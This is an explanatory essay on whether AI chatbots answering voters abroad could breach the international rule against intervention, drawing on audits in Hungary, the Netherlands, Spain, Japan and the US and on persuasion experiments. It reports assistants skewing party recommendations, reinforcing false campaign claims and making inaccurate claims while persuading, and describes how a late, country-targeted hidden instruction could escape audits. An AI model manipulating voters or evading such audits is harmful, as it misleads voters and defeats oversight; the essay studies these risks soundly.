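# Can a globally deployed AI assistant amount to foreign interference in elections?

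## The question and the legal terms it turns on

AI assistants are chatbots and similar products that run on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to write replies. A few companies, mainly American and Chinese, offer the same assistants to the public in many countries. People ask them about politics, and some ask how to vote. International law has an old rule against states intervening in one another's affairs, including the choice of a government. States developed that rule with armed bands and economic pressure in mind, and how it applies to a foreign product that answers a voter's question is unsettled.

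*Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), a preliminary report by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a Berlin-based rights group, describes a test of Google's assistant, Gemini, on 24 March 2026, nineteen days before Hungary's parliamentary election. Using a connection that placed them in Hungary, researchers posed as an undecided voter, listed political views copied from the positions of Fidesz, then the governing party, and asked for advice on whom to vote for. They ran the prompt ten times, and Gemini recommended Fidesz every time.

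Google is an American company, so the United States is the home state in this exchange and Hungary, whose voters receive the answers, is the target state. The user asked for the answer and the views did match the party, so on its own the answer looks harmless. It looks less harmless given that Gemini put the main opposition party, Tisza, first in only one run in ten when the views were Tisza's. Whether any of this could breach international law depends partly on how such an answer comes about.

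### How an assistant comes to give a political answer

A developer first trains the model on a large body of text, much of it from the web, and most of what the model can say about a country's parties comes from this text. The developer decides what to collect and what to filter out, but other people wrote the text, and the developer can't collect text that doesn't exist yet. There is therefore less text about a party that rose recently. This is a likely reason why every answer ChatGPT gave to the Tisza profile in the Liberties test mentioned parties that were not running in 2026.

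The developer next trains the model on preferred answers. People, or other models, compare possible replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they rate highly. Because the developer writes the rating standards, it has a large say in whether the model will name a party, describe several or decline. The developer also writes instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. A company can rewrite these instructions in an afternoon, without retraining the model.

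Developers can clearly change how their assistants respond to political questions. Researchers at the Open University of Catalonia and Science4Insights put 61 political questions to six assistants in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque before Spain's election of 29 November 2026, repeating a study from January. ChatGPT directly recommended a party in 14% of answers, down from 43% in January, according to Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026). Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, did not show this fall and named a party in about 41% of answers. The researchers infer from the answers that the assistants' general reluctance comes from moderation by the companies, which want to avoid accusations of manipulation. The drop in ChatGPT's recommendations is unlikely to be due to chance, but an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI,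 which makes ChatGPT, retrained the model or changed a line in its instructions.

The remaining source is live web search, which many assistants use before they reply. Control over what they find is spread widely. The developer picks the search tool and the kinds of source it draws on, publishers decide whether to let AI companies' software read their sites, and political parties decide what to post.

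During Japan's 2026 Lower House election, Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, sent 36,300 queries from invented voters to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, with web search switched on. When the invented voter held left-wing views, all five models converged on the Japanese Communist Party, although two other parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, took equally left-wing positions on several of the same issues. The Communist Party keeps its website and newspaper open to all, while the major Japanese newspapers block AI crawlers. In a separate test, models often classed party publications as journalism. Three rival companies are unlikely to have all designed their models to favour the Communists, so the open website is a good candidate for the cause, but counting the links in an answer does not show which page influenced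 the recommendation.

Miyazaki and Hall isolated one of the developer's choices more cleanly by comparing two versions of Grok that differed only in whether the model also searched X, the social network that Musk owns. Adding X lowered the governing Liberal Democratic Party's share by 1.4 percentage points and the Communists' by 1.0, and raised Reiwa's by 1.9. The shift was small and mildly leftward, contrary to what many American observers would have guessed.

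Users supply political content too, and in Japan their contribution was the largest. Stating a position on a policy could change a party's chance of being recommended by 50 to 98 percentage points, compared with at most 7 for traits such as gender. Users' questions can also contain false claims. *Before and after the Hungarian elections*, by the Hungarian fact-checkers at Lakmusz, tested four assistants with questions such as whom to vote for so that Brussels would not take away pensioners' extra monthly payments. When a question contained an inaccurate Fidesz message, Gemini reinforced the error half the time, while ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot never did.

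A developer seems to have firm control over whether its assistant names a party, but much less control over which party it names. A skewed answer is therefore weak evidence that anyone intended the skew, which matters for the legal analysis later.

### Influence, interference and intervention

Newspapers and politicians use these three words almost interchangeably. Lawyers cannot, since only one of them names a breach of the non-intervention rule.

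**Influence** is any effect on another country's politics, lawful or not. A foreign film or a foreign central bank's interest rate can have it. It is not known whether Gemini's answers had any influence in Hungary. In *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, a summary of Liberties' full study, Eva Simon does not claim that the assistants affected the result, a two-thirds majority for Tisza. She also points out that an assistant can guide a voter without an explicit recommendation, since ChatGPT and Gemini often declined to say how to vote but then ranked the parties.

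**Interference** is unwelcome involvement in another state's affairs, whether or not any law forbids it. **Intervention** is the part of interference that international law prohibits. Lipovský (2024), in *Suitability of the Principle of Non-Intervention to Regulate Cyber Information Operations*, distinguishes the terms in nearly the same way. The difference is coercion. The legal scholar Craig Forcese writes that interference violates the rule against intervention only if the foreign state's conduct includes a coercive element. He adds that coercion is itself an uncertain concept, and that it may cover some covert efforts to manipulate elections.

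A good deal of conduct can therefore be harmful without breaking any rule of international law. An assistant that keeps directing one party's supporters to another party does those voters a disservice and may damage an election. The target state's government can fairly call this interference, even if it is lawful under international law.

### Where the non-intervention rule comes from

No article of the UN Charter expressly states the rule against intervention between states. The nearest one, Article 2(7), restrains the United Nations itself. The rule comes from customary international law, which depends on both what states do and their belief that the law requires them to do it, known as *opinio juris*. States everywhere roll out carpets for visiting presidents, but this practice has not become law because no government thinks it is legally obliged to follow it.

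In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, considered whether states intervened in each other's affairs so often that a rule built this way no longer held. The case concerned American support for the contras, armed groups fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The Court accepted that several states had recently helped opposition forces abroad, but found that no new legal right to intervene had come into being, because states had not claimed one. American officials had given political reasons for intervening in other countries, such as a government's ideology or its level of armaments, but in legal argument over Nicaragua the United States relied only on collective self-defence, an exception that everybody already accepted.

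The same reasoning applies to elections. A government that secretly meddles in a foreign vote and denies it when caught has not claimed a right to meddle. If anything, the denial suggests it knows other states would object.

The usual starting point for the content of the rule is the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (1970). The Assembly proclaimed in it that no state or group of states has the right to intervene, directly or indirectly and for any reason, in the internal or external affairs of another. It added that no state may use economic, political or other measures to coerce another into giving up the free exercise of its sovereign rights.

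General Assembly resolutions do not normally bind states, but the Court treated this one, from 1970, as good evidence of what states believe the law to be. It did so partly because the United States did not repeat a reservation it had made in 1965, when the American delegate dismissed an earlier resolution on the subject as a statement of political intention. The 1970 resolution restated the essentials of that earlier text among principles that the Assembly called "basic principles" of international law.

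One sentence of the Declaration goes further than the rest. It gives every state an inalienable right to choose its political system "without interference in any form by another State". Read alone, those words would outlaw a foreign minister's remark about somebody else's election, and with it much of ordinary diplomacy. The Court did not read the rule that way. Its formula, in paragraph 205 of the judgment, has two elements, and conduct must meet both:

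- **Reserved domain.** The conduct must bear on a matter that the target state may decide freely. The Court's examples were the choice of a political, economic, social and cultural system, and the making of foreign policy.
- **Coercion.** In the Court's words, "Intervention is wrongful when it uses methods of coercion in regard to such choices".

The judges called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention but did not define it, saying only that it is particularly obvious where a state uses force, either through its military or by backing armed groups inside another country. They said they were defining only those aspects of the principle that were relevant to the dispute before them, which was about guns, money and training for rebels. Anyone who applies paragraph 205 to a chatbot's answer is stretching a formula that the Court wrote for a very different case. States and scholars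 still disagree about how far coercion extends below the use of force, and most of the legal difficulty with AI assistants comes from that disagreement.

### Why elections fall within the reserved domain

The reserved domain is much easier to establish. An election is how a democratic state chooses its government, and the choice of a political system is the first of the Court's examples of matters within that domain. The Declaration's section on self-determination supports the same conclusion, since it recognises the right of all peoples to determine their political status freely and without external interference. Lipovský doubts that the non-intervention rule fits online campaigns aimed at foreign voters, but finds no problem with this element.

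The domain shrinks as states sign treaties, because a state is no longer free to decide what it has already promised to other states. Hungary, as a member of the European Union, cannot set its own tariffs. A state that has signed human rights treaties cannot lawfully bar a minority from voting, so a foreign government that condemns such a ban is not intruding on a choice the state is free to make. But no ordinary treaty settles which party should govern, which is the question the voter asks the assistant.

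Even a conversation with a single voter can probably bear on a state's choice of government, because this element concerns the subject of the conduct. A recommendation to vote for Fidesz is about who should govern Hungary whether one person reads it or a million do. Scale matters for other questions, such as whether the answers changed anything.

Elections easily meet this test, so meeting it does little to show that an act is unlawful. A London newspaper that endorses a candidate for the French presidency also addresses a matter in France's reserved domain, but nobody thinks the endorsement is unlawful.

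### Whom the rule binds, and what to ask in what order

The newspaper also does not breach the non-intervention rule because it is not a state. Both the Declaration and the Court's formula address states and groups of states, so Lipovský leaves private actors out of the analysis unless a state is responsible for what they do. If Google, acting entirely on its own, had Gemini lie to every Hungarian voter, it might well break Hungarian or European law, but it would not breach the non-intervention rule. A breach requires a legally recognised link between the conduct and a government, which lawyers call attribution.

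Judging a real case means settling several questions, and the order saves work:

1. What does the assistant tell voters, and does it tell voters in other countries something different? A single screenshot proves little when, as Liberties found, the same prompt can produce quite different answers.
2. Do the answers change how people vote?
3. Is a state responsible for the answers? If none is, the non-intervention rule drops out, however bad the answers are.
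4. Is the conduct coercive?
5. Is it deceptive? Some scholars would count covert or knowingly false influence on voters as intervention, but this deception test is a proposal and not settled law.

States have argued for decades over foreign stations that broadcast to their voters, so cross-border broadcasting can be used to check the answers about coercion and deception. Where the international rule does not apply, the target state can still regulate the assistant through its own election law, and the developer can adapt the assistant's political answers to each country.

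## Finding out what an assistant tells voters in different countries

An assistant's conversations with voters are private, so outsiders have to recreate them. In an audit, researchers pose as voters, ask the assistant set questions and score its answers. The Liberties test in Hungary was a small audit, and larger ones follow much the same plan. At each step, the auditor makes a choice that can create or hide a skew.

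### How to run an audit, and what can distort it

The auditor starts by inventing voter profiles, which are usually lists of policy positions, sometimes with an age, a job or a home town added. The profiles should cover the parties evenly, because if most of them are left-wing, an accurate assistant will mostly recommend left-wing parties and the totals will look biased. Auditors often copy profiles from party programmes, but these describe people who agree with one party about everything, and few voters do. An assistant may match these profiles correctly and still do badly with someone who wants lower taxes, more nurses and less immigration.

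Assistants choose their words partly at random, so the auditor also has to repeat each prompt. Liberties used ten runs, which is enough to detect a big difference but not to measure it precisely. Gemini recommended Fidesz in ten runs out of ten, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 100% for the true rate. With the Tisza profile, it recommended Tisza in one run out of ten, which gives an interval of almost 0% to 45%. The intervals don't overlap, so Gemini very probably did treat the two profiles differently, but 10% is too imprecise an estimate to quote as Tisza's rate. Repeating a prompt also doesn't show how much the results depend on its wording, and a slightly different prompt might have given other results in all ten runs.

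To learn whether an assistant treats voters in different countries differently, an auditor has to vary language and location separately. Someone who compares a Hungarian question sent from Budapest with an English one sent from London can't tell whether the language or the location caused a difference in the answers. Translation can also change the meaning of a voter's profile, since "liberal" sounds left-wing in Ohio and right-wing in The Hague. Because each country has its own parties, the auditor can't compare recommendations directly but can compare rates, such as how often the assistant names any party or how often its first choice is the party closest to the voter's profile.

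Measuring closeness requires an independent judgement of which party fits which voter. Established voting guides are better for this than opinion polls, because a voter who fits a party with 2% support should still hear about that party. The guides ask voters about a range of issues and compare their answers with the parties' positions. But a guide's result depends on which issues its makers picked, so two guides can disagree about the same voter, and an auditor who relies on one guide also relies on its makers' choice of issues.

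Answers can also shift with what the model infers about the user, which is hard to reproduce in a test. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) audited six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. They sent every question with no earlier conversation, so that one question could not affect the answer to the next. But they point out that real users have stored profiles and past chats that shape the replies, and that a long exchange may move the model towards the user's own view. An auditor can write traits into the prompt, as Miyazaki and Hall did in Japan, where traits such as gender made little difference compared with policy views. Even so, a prompt like this is a poor substitute for a year of daily conversations with the same person.

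An audit's results can also depend on how the auditor reaches the model. ISD queried five of its six models through an API, an interface that lets software send questions to a model directly. This is fast and cheap, but de la Fuente and colleagues warn that the API may leave out the hidden instructions and election safeguards that a company adds to its consumer app. Those instructions are the easiest place for a company to make a political choice, so an API audit can miss the choices a suspicious government would want to know about.

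### Two tests in the Netherlands

Before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), ran a much larger test than Liberties had, using 1,500 fictitious voter profiles. It compared four assistants with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, the country's two established online voting guides, according to its press release *AP warns* (2025). Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) lists the assistants as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the one from the French company Mistral.

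The assistants put one of two parties first in more than 56% of cases: the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right Freedom Party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of Greens and Labour. For one assistant the figure was above 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. The Socialists, the Party for the Animals, and the liberal parties D66 and VVD came first much less often. The Christian Democrats and three smaller parties almost never did, even when the profile exactly matched their views.

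Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) compares the 56% of cases in which the assistants put one of the two parties first with opinion polls, which gave those parties 20% and 16% of the vote. That comparison makes the assistants look better than they were, because the right benchmark is the share of profiles that fitted the two parties. Euronews (2025) reports 200 profiles for each party. This is hard to reconcile with a total of 1,500, given that 15 parties sat in parliament, but it suggests that the AP spread its profiles evenly. With an even spread over 15 parties, an accurate assistant would have put one of these two first in about 13% of cases, so 56% was roughly four times too high.

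The AP says the chatbots failed because companies did not build them as voting aids, and because they draw on training data that outsiders can't check and web pages that may be wrong or out of date. When a model recognises a right-wing or left-wing profile, it probably recommends the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA because they are the best-known parties on each side. The answers alone can't confirm this, but they make a partisan plot look improbable, since the assistants sent voters to two parties that oppose each other on nearly everything. A government that only wanted to polarise Dutch politics might welcome this result, but it would have needed influence over several rival companies in two countries to arrange it.

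The AP tested assistants again before the municipal elections of March 2026. On 12 March NL Times reported its warning that chatbots were ignoring local parties. Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, an article on a software company's blog, lists ChatGPT and Claude, the assistant from the American company Anthropic, among those that did so. Many Dutch local parties exist in only one municipality and leave little text for a model to learn from. The same problem probably hurt recently risen parties in Hungary, but here it favours every national party at once, in towns that are unlikely to interest any foreign government. The Dutch government acknowledged in written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the growing use of AI voting aids puts reliability and transparency under pressure, and said it was examining whether the state should have a role in protecting them.

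Both tests covered only the Netherlands. They show that the assistants served Dutch voters badly, but not whether they served voters in Germany or the United States any better.

### The 2026 audit in the United States

ISD's audit checked whether models tell people correctly how to vote, and left parties out. This gives it a much firmer benchmark, because a registration deadline is either right or wrong. In June 2026 de la Fuente and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.3, Meta's Muse Spark and V4 Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each of ten states they wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as whether a voter can vote by mail, and five leading questions built around disputed or false claims. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search on, which gave 2,400 answers.

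In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% left out something a voter needed, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Muse Spark twice gave election day as 4 November, a day late. Every model except Gemini gave an old deadline for Arizona voters whose ballot signature does not match the one on file. GPT-5.5 did best with 89%, followed by Gemini with 84%. Each model answered 150 questions once, so the gap between those two could easily be chance. The other four scored between 61% and 66%, too far below the top two to be chance.

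DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the only foreign model in the group, scored 63%, about the same as three of the five American models. It relied on outdated information more than any other model, in 20% of its English answers, and often gave dates from 2024. Outdated dates might keep Americans from voting, but they are weak evidence of Chinese interference, because Meta's model was just as unreliable overall and nobody supposes that Meta is trying to confuse voters.

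The clearest difference was between languages. All six models did worse in Spanish, and only 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete. Most of the drop came from omissions, such as leaving out a deadline or the option to cast a provisional ballot. Answers that cited no source, probably because the model had not searched the web, were complete only a third of the time, and less than a tenth of the time in Spanish. The two languages were nearly equal when leading questions contained false claims. The models refuted the claim in 91% of cases in English and 89% in Spanish, and endorsed it in only 1 or 2%.

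The audit also shows how much the wording of a question matters. Utah asks people who vote by mail for four digits of an identification number, but a ballot without them still counts if officials can verify the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked directly about the digits, 10 of 12 answers mentioned this fallback. When they asked about voting by mail more generally, only 4 of 36 did. An auditor who asked only direct questions would have concluded that the models give voters this information, but the voters who most needed it would usually not have received it.

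### Do models favour their home country?

Suspicion of a foreign assistant usually rests on the simple assumption that an American model promotes American interests and a Chinese model promotes Chinese ones. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in March 2025 by having GPT-4o, Grok, DeepSeek and a Mistral model rate six leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). The study collected between 1,200 and 10,000 survey responses per model.

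DeepSeek rated China's president, Xi Jinping, clearly higher than the Western models did. But it rated France's Emmanuel Macron higher still, and of the places it judged, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest, which the Chinese government would not have chosen. Mistral's model rated Macron no higher than the other models did. Both American models rated Donald Trump, then the sitting president, unfavourably, and Grok rated Ukraine's Volodymyr Zelenskyy very highly while Grok's owner, Elon Musk, was attacking him in public. DeepSeek was somewhat more favourable to Xi and China in Chinese than in English. These models are long out of date, but later work on newer ones also gives little support to the idea that models simply reflect the views of their home country or owner.

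Maxim Chupilkin, a political scientist at Oxford, has published three such experiments. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026), Chupilkin had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model vote on 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted without unanimity between 1946 and 2025. Each model received the full text of the resolution, was told not to assume that it represented any country, and could answer "support", "abstain" or "oppose". GPT-5 supported 97.3% of the resolutions, Gemini 88.5%, Claude 77.8% and DeepSeek 37.8%.

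Comparing these votes with those of real states is harder than it looks. A simple agreement score gives 1 when a model and a state vote the same way, 0.75 when only one of them abstains and 0 when they vote on opposite sides, and then takes the average. By this measure a model that supports nearly everything resembles any state that also supports nearly everything. Chupilkin therefore also used a method that political scientists developed for UN votes, which places every voter on a line. The method treats a voter's inclination to support a resolution as

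$$Z = \beta\theta + \epsilon$$

where θ is the voter's position on the line in that session, β is how sharply the resolution separates the two ends, and ε is random noise. Each resolution has its own two cut-off points, which turn Z into opposition, abstention or support and allow for how popular the resolution was overall. When support for a resolution has little to do with where voters stand on the line, its β is close to zero and it hardly affects anyone's position.

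For the years since 2001, this method puts GPT-5, Claude and Gemini closest to Russia among the five permanent members of the Security Council, and DeepSeek closest to France. All four are farthest from the United States. On average, GPT-5 is 0.25 from Russia and 2.41 from the United States, on a scale where 1 is the standard deviation across all voters. The simple agreement score puts the three American models closest to China, and DeepSeek farthest from it.

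The experiment is too weak to show that OpenAI's model is pro-Russian. The General Assembly had already adopted every text in the sample, and many of them support aims that are hard to oppose. In 2020, for example, it passed a resolution on the right to food by 187 votes to 2, with the United States against, and all four models supported it. The wording alone gives a model no reason to reflect US objections to the wider diplomatic package. The experiment also used only one English prompt and one answer per resolution, which is little evidence of a fixed position. Still, it supports Chupilkin's warning against inferring a model's alignment from its developer's country.

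What happens when the model does see a country's name? In *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), Chupilkin gave the same four models two bland policies, a shared platform for customs paperwork and another for reporting cyber attacks. He changed a single sentence, which said that the United States, the European Union, China or Russia supported the policy. The models rated each version ten times from 0 to 100, once giving only a number and once adding a short justification, which made 640 ratings in all. These are the averages over both policies:

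| Model | Answer requested | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Number only | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | With reasons | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | Number only | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet | With reasons | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini | Number only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| Gemini | With reasons | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
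| DeepSeek | Number only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek | With reasons | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

The American models rated policies lower when China or Russia backed them, by almost 50 points in Gemini's case. A general distrust of China and Russia, which is common in English-language writing about customs data and cyber security, fits these results better than a bias toward each model's home country. The American models rated policies backed by the European Union about as highly as those backed by the United States, and the Chinese model DeepSeek rated Chinese-backed policies 13 points below American-backed ones once it had to give reasons.

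The two experiments used the same models, but their results seem to conflict. GPT-5 votes much like Russia when it reads a resolution without the states' votes, yet it trusts a proposal less when it reads that Russia supports it. Both results can hold because approving of a text is different from trusting its sponsor, but an auditor who ran only one experiment could have reported that GPT-5 was pro-Russian or anti-Russian, depending on which one. The sponsor experiment is also limited as a guide to real use because its prompt told the models that they were taking part in a survey simulation, which voters would not say.

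The language of the question may matter more than the home country. For *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), Chupilkin tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in September 2026. Each model scored its agreement with twenty statements about Russia's war in Ukraine, half with a Russian framing and half with a Ukrainian one. The models scored every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 responses. The balance is the average agreement with the Russian statements minus the average agreement with the Ukrainian ones. It ranges from −100 to 100, and negative numbers favour Ukraine.

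The balance was negative in every language, but its size varied. It was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Chupilkin matched languages to countries and found that countries whose languages produced more Russia-leaning answers tended to have publics with a better opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors).

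He suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training text, though he does not trace any. A more ordinary explanation is that people who write in Swedish and people who write in Mandarin hold different views on the war, and the models learned from both. Some of the variation may not be political. A model that understands a language poorly tends to give everything middling scores, which moves the balance towards zero. This could explain the result for Sango, but not those for Russian or Mandarin. Only software checked the translations, so small differences between languages deserve little weight, but the 25-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian is probably too big to be a translation error.

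One assistant can therefore give voters in the same country different political answers. Latvia was one of the most pro-Ukrainian countries in the study, and it has a large Russian-speaking minority. Its Latvian and Russian speakers may get noticeably different accounts of the war in Ukraine, even if nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google thought about Latvia. The three companies' models also ranked countries in a broadly similar order, as we would expect if the differences come from training text they share.

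### From a skew to a purpose

A well-designed audit can establish that something in the question changes the answer. Chupilkin changed only the sponsor's name, so the name caused the difference in scores. An audit of answers can't establish that anyone intended the difference, because a deliberate instruction and an unintended effect of the training text can produce the same scores. Finding out whether such differences change votes takes experiments on people.

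Evidence of a purpose has to come from somewhere else, and Chang and colleagues found a hint of it in the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to rate Xi and explain the rating, its reasoning included a need to acknowledge Xi's role in China's development "while avoiding commentary on domestic policies". Its answer then included a promise of resolute support for Xi's leadership. This is better evidence of a rule than any average score, since a model is unlikely to write such a sentence about avoiding domestic policies unless something in its training or instructions taught it to avoid the subject. But a model's written reasoning is not always a true account of how it reached an answer. It is also impossible to tell from the sentence whether the rule came from the company or from the Chinese state, which is the important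 question for the law.

Internal documents would reveal more, because a hidden instruction to favour one party, or a rating guide that rewarded praise of it, would show intent even if it did not change the assistant's answers. Chang and colleagues also found that a one-line instruction to regard a leader more favourably made GPT-4o and DeepSeek more willing to agree with flattering falsehoods, such as the claim that Trump did not really lose the 2020 election.

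Even-handed answers don't rule out interference either. De la Fuente and colleagues note that developers may change how their products handle election questions as a vote approaches, usually for good reasons. But a company that wanted to interfere could add an instruction for users in a single country in the last week of the campaign, long after auditors had collected the assistant's answers.

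## Estimating whether its answers change votes

Under several accounts of unlawful intervention, whether an act is unlawful depends partly on how severely it affected the target state, so a government that complains about a foreign assistant will probably have to say how many votes the assistant changed. Nobody has measured this in a real election. The auditors in Hungary and the Netherlands recorded answers given to invented voters, so their audits can't show whether the answers changed anyone's vote. Other researchers have measured how much real people's preferences shifted after talking with a model.

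In most of these experiments, the researchers told the model to persuade. An ordinary assistant that gives a lopsided picture of the parties hasn't been given that instruction, so the results don't describe what Gemini did in Hungary. But they suggest what a developer, or a government with power over one, could achieve by adding it.

### Models told to argue for a candidate

The best-known experiments appear in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. The researchers recruited voters before national elections in three countries and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they preferred one leading candidate to the other. Each participant then chatted with a model that argued for one of the two, and gave a new rating afterwards. The researchers told the model which candidate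 the participant preferred and instructed it to be respectful and stick to facts. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to the journal's press release (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

| Country | Participants | Timing | Shift among voters who opposed the model's candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | Two months before the 2024 election | 3.9 points towards Harris, 1.5 or 2.3 towards Trump |
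| Canada | 1,530 | The week before the April 2025 election | About 10 points |
| Poland | 2,118 | The two weeks before the May 2025 election | About 10 points |

Sources differ on the Trump figure. Waldron (2026), in the Cornell University release *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, gives 1.51 points, while the co-author Gabriela Czarnek gives 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* also puts it above two. On any of these figures, the American effects were much smaller than the Canadian and Polish ones, perhaps because most Americans already knew so much about Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*, report shifts of ten points or more in another experiment, on a Massachusetts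 ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, about which fewer people probably had a settled view.

People who already supported the model's candidate moved only slightly, so Vargiu and Nai put the average effect in the United States at 2 to 3 points, compared with less than one point for political advertising. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

Most of the model's persuasive effect came from citing facts. When the researchers stopped it from citing any, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Most of the model's claims were accurate, but in all three countries it made more inaccurate claims when it argued for the right-leaning candidate, although the researchers had given it the same instruction to stick to facts. A campaign could therefore spread falsehoods through a model without instructing it to do so.

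*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study published in *Science* at the same time, looked at what makes these conversations persuasive. It collected nearly 77,000 responses from British adults who talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message GPT-4o had written. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of those conversations remained after a month.

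The instructions made a large difference. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Extra training for persuasiveness also increased their effect, making a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point, less than the usual worries about microtargeting would suggest.

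The models were less accurate when they made more factual claims. The newer version of GPT-4o in the study made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and 78% of the time under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because a model told to make things up made more false claims and was no more persuasive. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people who initially disagreed by an estimated 26.5 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate. Someone trying to sway foreign voters therefore has little reason to ask a model for false claims, but the model may make them anyway.

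AI models also change people's opinions more than skilled human debaters do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had three weeks to prepare, but they moved opinions by 8.3 points, while the models moved them by about 13. The models wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. A model limited to human length and speed only tied with the debaters, who by then had received about eight hours of coaching. A government that hires people to argue with foreign voters online would change opinions more per conversation if it used a model instead.

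### Assistants that nobody told to persuade

There is less evidence on ordinary assistants, and it is older. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 695 registered American voters discuss Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo over five exchanges. Another 240 people wrote down their political thoughts without talking to a model. The researchers did not ask the models to persuade anyone, but all three leaned towards Biden whichever candidate the voter preferred.

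Participants divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after the task. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4 among those who talked with a model. The effect relative to people who only wrote was between 1.5 and 2.3 points, depending on the model. Biden supporters did not shift, while Trump supporters shifted 2.5 points toward Biden and undecided participants shifted 4.2.

Potter and colleagues also report that Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7% to 4.6%, which sounds much more dramatic than the average shift. But they counted anyone above 50 as a Biden voter, so an undecided person who moved from 50 to 51 counted as a full vote. The average is safer to use in an election estimate.

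A more slanted model did not always have more influence. Llama 3 favoured Biden most strongly and moved undecided participants furthest, but it moved Trump supporters by less than a point. GPT-4, which had the mildest slant, moved Trump supporters by more than three points. Some Trump supporters noticed the bias and hardened their views, and one complained about "the crap the AI spouted (though well spoken)".

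The comparison group received no new information, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the models' slant from the effect of learning about the candidates' policies. Work from 2026 still supports the general finding. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had designed the summaries to do so. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Dolan (2026) calls the shifts subtle and says they occurred even when the summaries were accurate.

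In the American presidential race, a model with no instruction to persuade moved people by about 2 points, and a model that argued for a candidate moved them by 2 to 3. The experiments used different models, candidates and numbers of exchanges, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Whoever writes an instruction to persuade can also choose which party benefits, while an accidental skew can push voters in opposite directions, as it did in the Dutch audit.

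### How many voters ask an assistant

An assistant can only change the votes of people who ask it about politics. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025), from a group of Dutch universities, reports a survey that asked 1,220 people before the October 2025 Dutch election how likely they were to seek advice from an AI tool on candidates, parties or election issues. Ten per cent were likely to, 13% might and 77% were unlikely to. The share who were likely to ask fell with age, from 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 to 8.4% of those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

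AlgoSoc converts the 10% into 1.8 million citizens, but that is a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children. A tenth of the electorate is about 1.3 million.

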